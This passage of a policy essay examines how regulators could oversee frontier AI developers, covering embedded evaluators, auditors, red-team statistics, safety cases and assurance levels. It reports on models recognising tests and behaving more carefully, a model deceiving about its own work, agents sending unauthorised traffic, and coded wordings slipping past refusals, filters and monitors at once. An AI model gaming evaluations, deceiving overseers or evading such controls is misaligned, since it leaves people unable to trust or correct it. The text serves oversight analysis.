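Frontier AI suits this model in one respect, which is that it has few companies. Six teams of 20 would need 120 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year including support, the total would be $60 million, and D's one-sixth share would be 0.05 per cent of its revenue. It would be harder to find 120 people with the right skills than to fund them.

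The officials might not need to be based on site. A nuclear inspector has to see valves and control rooms, but most evidence about AI controls is digital, and British bank supervisors generally work from their own offices. Inspectors on site can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage developed. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant's condition.

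### Evidence from bank supervision

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) tested whether more attention from supervisors makes banks safer. Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would mislead. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and examiners in each devote extra hours to its largest banks. A bank that ranks near the top of one district therefore gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with larger banks. The researchers matched such pairs and found that the more closely supervised banks had less risky loans, less volatile results and smaller losses in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

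This is good evidence that supervision can reduce risk without hindering companies, although banks that dominate their district may differ from the banks they were matched with in ways the data do not capture. It is of limited relevance to AI because bank examiners have long experience of which loans go bad, and nobody has comparable experience with filters meant to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons.

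Discretion also produces inconsistent judgements. State and federal examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed timetable, which allowed *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) to compare how they rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. Bank failure rates were higher in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. The paper found no support for the suspicion that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the banks. The difference had more to do with the weight each side gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with resources.

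D's filter could likewise satisfy one official but not another. Officials in a state where developers employ many people and pay a lot of tax may also be more reluctant than others to delay a release. Having two agencies take turns would at least expose such differences, but it would also create more work for D and some confusion about whose view counts.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private auditors can supply expertise that a government lacks, but they may depend on the company they are judging. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each polluting factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories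 exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians checked some of the measurements by repeating them, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution, mainly those that had been polluting the most.

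An AI law could copy most of this. D would pay a fee into a fund, and the regulator would choose the auditor. But the experiment changed several things together, so it does not show that choosing the auditor mattered more than the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy, because no instrument can measure a filter's true strength the way a probe measures a chimney's emissions. A second team could repeat the attacks on D's filter and compare results, which would expose a lazy auditor but not a weakness that both teams had missed. There are also few qualified auditors, and some already work with the developers.

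Outside evaluators have so far worked on terms that leave companies with much of the control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could withdraw partway through for any reason and could remove non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. An organisation with no legal powers may have to accept terms like these to get any access.

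### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The tests also miss the procedures around a model, such as whether a company monitors every place where it uses the model. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to do the work.

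Anthropic committed to such evaluators on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic was the first developer to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level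 access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Only METR has these rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. If D had a similar arrangement, the outsiders who knew most about its filter might be less free than other outsiders to discuss it.

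On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements that let four organisations (METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire) see some of the material its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway through training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

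OpenAI gives assessors less access to its people than Anthropic does. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

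OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it well short of Altman's promise. That seems right. If D adopted the same terms, the engineer who proposed the better filter might not be on the approved list, and the evaluators might not be able to open the messages containing the argument over its cost.

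Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. Anthropic has compared its scheme with the permanent examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank does not pick its examiners or decide which rooms they may enter. The rights that the two companies have described let evaluators look and publish, but the companies still decide whether to train or release a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible when a report would show attackers a weakness, but a company could release a model before the report is published.

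On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would make some of this compulsory. It would require embedded evaluators and independent safety testing, and give the government authority to block unsafe models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, warned that developers might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but noted that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

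### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator about the $30 million improvement without being asked. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial markets regulator. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

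Existing whistleblower protection for AI workers is narrower than it may appear. California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes D's filter engineers but not a colleague in sales who overhears the argument. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals of staff in 2026 show the risks of letting companies police themselves.

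Legislators could protect whistleblowers among everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and offer them rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Even a 30 per cent share of SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation would be only $300,000. A senior engineer at D may own shares worth many times that and could lose them by speaking out. Larger rewards would help, but they would also attract weak claims, and D could tell fewer people about its problems as a result.

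### What can go wrong with close oversight

Officials who spend years with one company can come to see things as its managers do. This is a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and found excessive deference to banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Wills expects the danger to be greatest where companies can pay much more than the government, as AI developers can.

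An agency can move its staff between companies every few years and make them wait before taking a job with a developer they supervised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods for its assessors, along with conflict disclosures. But rotation loses some of the knowledge that made a dedicated team useful, and long waiting periods discourage the experts the agency most needs from joining. The agency can also examine one question at every developer at once, such as what each did with its engineers' proposals for better filters. An official who had grown used to D's excuses would then see that a competitor had made the improvement, unless every developer had refused it.

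Companies speak more freely to supervisors who keep confidences, but secrecy makes it harder for the public to tell whether a supervisor has been captured. A second body with full access, such as a legislative committee or an inspector general, could review a sample of the supervisor's decisions. Its members would need to understand the technical evidence, and they could also become too trusting. The supervisor could also publish summaries that state what it left out and why, as METR can at Anthropic, but readers would still have to take its word for the most sensitive facts.

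A regulator that held details of every developer's weaknesses would be a better target for thieves than any single developer. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as approved devices, a list of permitted programs and controls that let researchers read transcripts only from models they are authorized to see. Officials can reduce the risk further by examining model weights and the most dangerous test results on the company's premises. But the company would then control the computers they used and could see which files they opened, and it might work out what the officials suspected.

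Finally, disclosure duties can make a company even less willing to learn about its risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR acknowledged this problem in a preliminary note on transparency and suggested that companies could disclose some findings only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Confidential disclosure spares D bad publicity, but D would still have to pay to fix what it finds and would still face a penalty if the finding proves a breach. A regulator can offer lower penalties for self-reporting and make particular tests compulsory, but D could still run those tests carelessly or avoid looking for dangers that no rule covers. Officials could reduce that temptation by sending in their own testers without notice, because those testers might find a weakness before D reports it.

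## Judging risk controls from incomplete tests

Officials who have obtained Developer D's test results, logs and internal messages still have to decide how much these prove. Suppose D's testers made 3,000 attempts to get material help with a biological weapon from the new model, and none succeeded. This is compatible with D's figure of 96 per cent for blocked requests, because most of the requests that are not blocked produce nothing useful on their own. Even so, the result does not rule out considerable risk.

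### What a clean run of tests proves

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and assume that p is the same for every attempt and that no attempt affects another. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that the tests have not excluded with 95 per cent confidence, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

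With 3,000 attempts, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were that high, about 1,000 of a million serious attempts would succeed, and 20 people who tried 50 times each would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success between them. The true rate may be far lower, but D would need other evidence to show it.

D would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to exclude a success rate of 1 in 100,000. At ten minutes each, these would take one specialist 25 working years. Software can attack much faster, though mostly with variations on known methods. A single success in n attempts would raise the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

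### Why the bound fails in practice

The rule of three works for a batch of parachutes because the ones a tester opens are much like the ones people will jump with. D's test attempts may be quite unlike those of real attackers, who study the filter, drop what fails and share what works. In 2025, researchers tailored attacks to particular defences and defeated many that had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests. If one attacker posts online a wording that always works, nearly everyone who copies it will succeed, whatever success rate D measured before.

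D's attempts are also not independent. If its testers used 30 methods 100 times each, the 3,000 attempts are closer to 30 trials, one for each method. By the rule of three, about one method in ten could then work, and an attacker needs to find only one that does.

Tests can also miss failures that appear only when people use a model for longer or in different ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model built for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught, and the company paused access. OpenAI concluded that a test should match real use, including how long the model works, and built new tests from those failures. It says that improving the model's results on these tests made the model behave more safely in use. D's testers could make a similar mistake by sending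 the filter one dangerous request at a time, when a patient attacker would spread harmless-looking questions over several weeks.

Any update to D's model or filter can also make the result obsolete. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

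Tests are also less informative when a model can tell it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some said so in their written reasoning. Suppose D's model recognised two-thirds of the attempts as tests and was more careful in those. Only 1,000 attempts would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound would triple to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognised them all, the tests would give no bound. The problem is less serious for D's filter, a separate program that screens requests, than for the model's own refusals or the conduct of AI agents. OpenAI has proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests and set blocking thresholds, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The tracking is useful, but a low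 count could mean either that the model rarely recognises tests or that it rarely mentions doing so.

Incomplete tests are still useful, because a bad result is much stronger evidence than a good one. If even one specialist gets material help, the claim that nobody can is false. In the internal tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A good result from the same tests would have been much weaker evidence about the model's honesty.

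### Breaking an assurance into claims

A reviewer therefore needs evidence from several sources, and should begin by working out exactly what D is claiming. Nobody can test a statement that the filter "reliably prevents" help with biological weapons, because it does not specify which version, which users or how reliably. A reviewer could ask D to replace it with four claims about the version on sale:

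- The filter screens every request and every answer, by whatever route a customer reaches the model.
- The filter stops every method of attack that D knows about.
- The filter withstands skilled people who adapt their methods to it.
- D's other controls catch dangerous use that the filter misses.

This list helps to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is treating one part of a company's operations as if it represented the whole. For example, D's testers may have attacked the filter in its public app while D's own researchers used a copy of the model with no filter. The claims should therefore cover internal use or expressly exclude it.

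For each control, the reviewer then asks whether it is well designed, in place and operating. A filter that reads only English is badly designed, however reliably it runs. A well-designed filter may be missing from the version that D supplies through another company's cloud service. A filter that is in place everywhere may let requests through unchecked when traffic is heavy. D's 3,000 attempts mainly test the design. To check whether the filter is in place and operating, the reviewer needs system settings, logs and interviews with the people who run it.

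Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise argue that officials need both to test models and to examine what companies do. Officials can find through testing that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, or learn from examining the company that it never ran a test it had promised. The group would let private verifiers check whether a company follows its framework, but only government would judge whether the framework is good enough.

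### Sampling the records

D keeps a log of changes to the filter's settings, with 4,000 entries for the past year. A reviewer who cannot read them all can read a random sample. If 5 per cent of the entries are defective, the chance that 60 random entries are all sound is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. A sample of 60 therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one defective entry. The rule of three applies here again, since 3/60 is 5 per cent.

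If only 1 per cent of the entries are defective, the same sample has only a 45 per cent chance of including one, and the reviewer would have to read about 300 entries to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The calculation also depends on the reviewer picking the entries and being able to recognise a defect. If D picks them, it can leave out the defective ones.

A random sample is likely to miss the few records that matter most. Suppose 12 of the 4,000 entries record a manager overriding the filter in an emergency. A random sample of 60 would have only about a 17 per cent chance of including any of them. The reviewer should read all 12 and sample the rest.

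Records can also be incomplete. A reviewer who samples the log cannot find a change that nobody logged, so the reviewer should also start from events in the computer system and look for the matching entries. For training, OpenAI suggests storing transcripts of agents' activity in a form that nobody can later alter, such as write-once storage. This would help protect entries once they are stored, but it cannot ensure that D stores them.

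### Repeating D's tests and commissioning attacks

A reviewer can check whether D ran its tests as described by repeating some of them. The reviewer should choose which to repeat and run them on the version customers use, since D may have tested a more cautious one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that the audited model is the one deployed.

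The reviewer should also ask for the results of every run of a test, including those that D left out of its report. Suppose a weak filter has a 10 per cent chance of getting through a test without a failure. If D runs the test ten times, it has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one clean run, and it could report only that run without giving any false numbers.

A repeated test misses the same weaknesses as the original, so the reviewer also needs red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and attack the filter in their own way. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argues that red-teaming's basic limitations can make a safety assessment invalid, and that companies have not rigorously justified the numerical thresholds in their frameworks. Both criticisms apply to D's filter. A team may fail to break it because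 the team lacks skill, time or budget, and D and the reviewer may disagree afterwards about whether an answer amounted to "material help". The reviewer can settle what counts as material help in advance by having independent biologists write it down.

Two teams that test without communicating can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one team finds ten ways past the filter and the other finds eight, with four appearing on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40 per cent. If its eight are also 40 per cent of all the weaknesses, the total is 20. The teams have found 14 different ones between them, so about six would remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

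The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate of six is therefore better treated as a warning that weaknesses remain than as a count of them. If both teams used the same AI tool to generate attacks, the overlap would provide little evidence of how many weaknesses remain.

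### Controls that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one control by pointing to others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and explains that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. The principle is sound, and engineers in many industries use it, but it helps less when the layers fail for the same reasons.

Suppose D has three controls: the model refuses dangerous requests, the filter blocks them, and a monitor looks for suspicious accounts. If each misses 1 in 100 dangerous attempts for unrelated reasons, all three miss the same attempt only once in a million. But D may have trained the controls on the same examples, so all three may miss requests written in a particular code. If they do, and 1 attempt in 1,000 uses that code, about 1 in 1,000 attempts gets past all three, a thousand times more than if their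 misses were unrelated.

To find shared causes of failure, a reviewer can list what each control depends on, such as training data, underlying models, computer accounts and staff, and look for anything that appears more than once. The reviewer can then disable each shared item, or feed it false information, and see how many controls stop working. The reviewer should also try any attack that beats one control on the others, because testing each control separately cannot reveal a failure they share.

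OpenAI's own account suggests looking at how training affects monitoring. It says that monitoring depends on how clearly a model's reasoning and actions reveal bad behaviour, and that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. Training that made a model both more inclined to cheat and less open about it would weaken two layers at once. OpenAI says it measures how easy its models are to monitor during training and before deployment, which is the right kind of check. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape its isolated training systems. This is valuable, but attackers from the same family of models may overlook the same things.

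At the end, the reviewer should write down what remains unknown. For D, the list might include languages that nobody tested, attacks lasting more than 30 days and how many capable people will attempt an attack. For each gap, the reviewer should record why it exists, what evidence would close it and the date by which D will provide that evidence, or state that no evidence could close it.

### Safety cases and how reviewers challenge them

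Somebody has to explain why these separate findings show that the product is safe enough. A safety case makes this the company's responsibility. The company's argument has to be defensible for a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The company states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so that a reader can see which conclusion depends on which test.

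*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies the main kinds of argument a developer can make. The developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to cause catastrophic harm. If the model has that ability, the developer can argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause such harm. The first argument is the easiest to support, but it stops working as models improve. If D's model gives expert help when testers switch the filter off, D has to rely on its safeguards, and its argument is only as strong as the evidence that they work.

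A reviewer can challenge the evidence, the reasoning or the completeness of D's case. D might argue that the filter survived 3,000 attempts, so skilled attackers cannot get past it, so the release does not materially increase the risk of an attack. The reviewer could challenge the evidence by finding that D tested an older version of the filter. Even if the tests were perfect, the reasoning has a gap because 3,000 attempts by D's staff do not represent skilled attackers. The case is also incomplete because it omits the risk that somebody could steal the model's weights and run it without any filter. D should have to answer each challenge in writing or change its claim.

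This method exposes weak arguments well, but it is worse at exposing dangers that neither D nor the reviewer has imagined. A neatly drawn argument can also give a reader more confidence than the evidence justifies. The method is also new to frontier AI. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* described the methodology as early-stage and said more research was needed to establish best practice.

### The Nimrod and paper safety

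A safety case can miss the dangers it is meant to identify. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a government-commissioned inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence team, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

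The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people writing the case therefore looked for documents to support a conclusion they already held. Like D's clean run of tests, the aircraft's record could not rule out a rare fault, and the aircraft had aged over those years.

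Haddon-Cave (2017) later spoke of a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The faults he listed included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. An AI regulator can test for several of these. It could ask D's filter engineers whether they recognise the system the safety case describes. It could ask D for a summary short enough for its directors to read, and for the three weakest points in the argument. It could check whether D changed anything as a result of writing the case. If D changed nothing, it may well have written the case to justify a decision it had already made.

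The inquiry also recommended calling the documents "risk cases", so that authors would start with what might go wrong. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after the inquiry. A new name alone would probably have changed little. Requiring authors to start with the best argument against release would better serve the inquiry's purpose.

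### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most discussion of AI safety cases is about whether to release a model, but the Hugging Face attack happened before release. Belfield (2024) had already suggested, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that governments might require a structured case before a company began a large training run. The company would describe the abilities and risks it expected, its security and its testing plans. Outside assessors would comment, and a regulator might eventually have to approve the run, as regulators do for rocket launches.

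On 28 September 2026, OpenAI made a related proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

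The guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Some are specific enough for an official to check. For example, a monitoring system should be able to alert a person on call and pause a run automatically. Mowshowitz's outline adds approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and recorded dissents in which staff explain how a run might go wrong. A regulator could read the dissents, see how managers answered them and compare them with later incidents.

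Mowshowitz thinks full adoption would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice, but the measures still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is right that a list of good measures is different from an argument that they are enough. D could complete every item and still be unable to say how likely its model was to escape. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. Mowshowitz would also like OpenAI to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when its controls stop it, which would give reviewers many more cases to learn from than successful escapes alone.

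By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee them. These measures go further than the September guidelines, but this is the company's own account, and the reviewers it names all belong to OpenAI or its foundation. A regulator would want to read both a safety case that led OpenAI to stop a run and one that did not.

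### How much confidence an audit can give

The public usually learns about a safety case from someone's summary, so readers need to know how thoroughly that person examined it. Accountants already distinguish "limited" assurance from the more demanding "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that D's safeguards are very poor.

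| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months; can query several versions of the model, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
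| 3: high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

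Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the first was already achievable and the second would be by the middle of the year. They thought heavy investment might make the third possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

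D is unlikely to object mainly to the cost, since a $1 million audit would take 0.005 per cent of its yearly revenue. Skilled auditors are scarcer than money, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

The levels are most useful when a regulator matches them to particular claims. Limited assurance may be enough for a claim that the filter stops well-known attacks, because any competent team can try those attacks. It does little to support a claim that nobody at D runs an unfiltered copy of the model, since auditors at that level accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. For that claim the regulator would want the third level, which lets auditors look wherever they choose. Brundage and colleagues also require someone other than the company to pay for audits at that level.

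Assurance levels mainly address the danger that D misleads its auditors, and higher levels do less about scientific uncertainty. If D is honestly mistaken about its filter, better access helps only to the extent that someone knows what to look for. Even with full access to an honest company, auditors at the third level may miss weaknesses in techniques that the whole industry uses.

### A graded judgement on Developer D's filter

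A reviewer who must choose between "adequate" and "inadequate" will be tempted to fail a control just because it is unproven, or to pass it just because no one has found a defect. Using three grades avoids both errors. A claim is "shown inadequate" if the reviewer has found a specific failure that defeats it. It is "not shown adequate" if the reviewer knows of no such failure but the evidence is too weak to support the claim. It is "supported" if the evidence is good enough for a stated version, use and period.

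Suppose the reviewer of D's filter spends three months on the procedure, with access at roughly the second level, and reaches these findings.

| D's claim | What the reviewer found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The filter screens every request and answer | Three of 60 sampled entries show that staff switched it off for a customer and never switched it back on | Shown inadequate |
| It stops every method of attack that D knows about | The reviewer repeated 200 of D's 3,000 attempts on the version now on sale, including all 30 methods, and none succeeded | Supported until the next update |
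| It withstands skilled people who adapt | Two teams found 14 ways past it in 30 days; D has since closed all 14, and the overlap suggests that at least six more remain | Not shown adequate |
| D's other controls catch what it misses | One coded wording got past the model's refusals, the filter and the account monitor | Shown inadequate |

The reviewer should not average the grades. D needs the first claim to be true however strong the others are, because even a perfect filter has no effect on a customer's requests if they bypass it. Based on the three bad entries in the sample, probably between 1 and 14 per cent of the log's entries are bad, or about 40 to 560 entries. But this defect is also the easiest to repair, because D can search the whole log, switch the filter back on and add an alarm, and the reviewer can draw a new sample a month later.

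The third claim is harder to grade. While the 14 weaknesses were open, its grade was "shown inadequate". D's repairs removed the known failures but did not show that the filter would withstand the next skilled team. The estimate that six more weaknesses remain is grounds for suspicion, but the reviewer cannot identify any of them. The evidence for the claim would get stronger if a fresh team found nothing in another 30 days, and weaker if it quickly found five more.

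The file should also include the $30 million improvement. Suppose D's engineers run the improved filter against the 14 attacks and it stops 11 without any repairs. This would show that a stronger filter was available and that its advantage extends to attacks its designers had not seen. It would not by itself show that the filter D released was inadequate, since that depends on how demanding the duty is. If a claim is found "not shown adequate", whether D loses as a result depends on who has the burden of proof.

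Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and halt development or deployment whenever a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute, until the dispute is resolved. This would give D a strong reason to produce evidence quickly. But some disputes about AI controls may never be resolved, and the rule would then permanently ban products that might be safe, only because their controls were "not shown adequate". A regulator can reduce that danger by stating, with the grade, what evidence would change it.

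D could also make a smaller claim by limiting the model's advanced biology functions to 200 laboratories whose identity it had checked. It would then no longer have to show that the filter could withstand anyone. The reviewer would still have to check that nobody else could reach those functions, but 3,000 attempts without a success would be much better evidence about a few hundred known users than about everyone in the world.

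## Judging a company's culture

In three of the 60 log entries the reviewer sampled at Developer D, staff had switched the filter off for a customer and never switched it back on. D can correct those cases in an afternoon. But whether the lapse recurs depends on things that no test of the filter can measure, such as whether an engineer who notices a gap will tell someone who can fix it.

Habits of this kind make up a company's risk culture. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) define it in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* as the norms of behaviour that shape how well people identify, understand, openly discuss, escalate and act on risks. Culture matters more when tests are incomplete, because the regulator must rely on the company to maintain controls that nobody is checking and to pass on bad news. Suppose a warning about D's filter must go through four people to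 reach the executive who can delay a release. If each passes on 95 per cent of such warnings, 81 per cent will reach the executive, but if each passes on 80 per cent, only 41 per cent will.

Even a company with great technical skill can be slow to understand early signs of trouble. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's finding that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The delay does not prove that OpenAI had a poor culture, since the first signs may have been ambiguous. A regulator would want to know who heard about the traffic in May and what they did next.

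### How supervisors examine culture

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has supervised behaviour and culture since 2010, having concluded that one cause of the financial crisis was how directors behaved within governance structures that looked adequate. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* reports more than 50 assessments by 2015 at banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices.

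A DNB team, which includes psychologists, begins with the company's circumstances and any concerns its ordinary supervisors have raised. It then chooses which patterns to examine, mainly in how the board makes decisions, leads, communicates and behaves as a group. The team reads minutes and interviews directors separately. Officials also sit in on a board meeting and note who speaks first, who gets interrupted and whether anyone's mind changes. They compare what they saw with what the directors told them, report the patterns to the board and explain what they expect to change. At D, an observer might notice that the head of safety speaks only after the chief executive has stated a preference.

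More than half of the boards that DNB assessed had serious problems, including dominant chief executives, docile colleagues and decisions made outside board meetings. DNB tends to choose companies that already worry it, so this figure does not describe the whole sector.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published guidance on risk culture in April 2014. The FSB (2014) intended it as a basis for informed conversations between supervisors and boards. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists its four indicators:

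- **Tone from the top:** whether leaders act on the values they announce. At D, an official could check whether the chief executive has ever accepted a delay for safety reasons.
- **Accountability:** whether particular people own particular risks and face consequences for neglecting them.
- **Effective communication and challenge:** whether staff can dispute a decision and get a proper answer.
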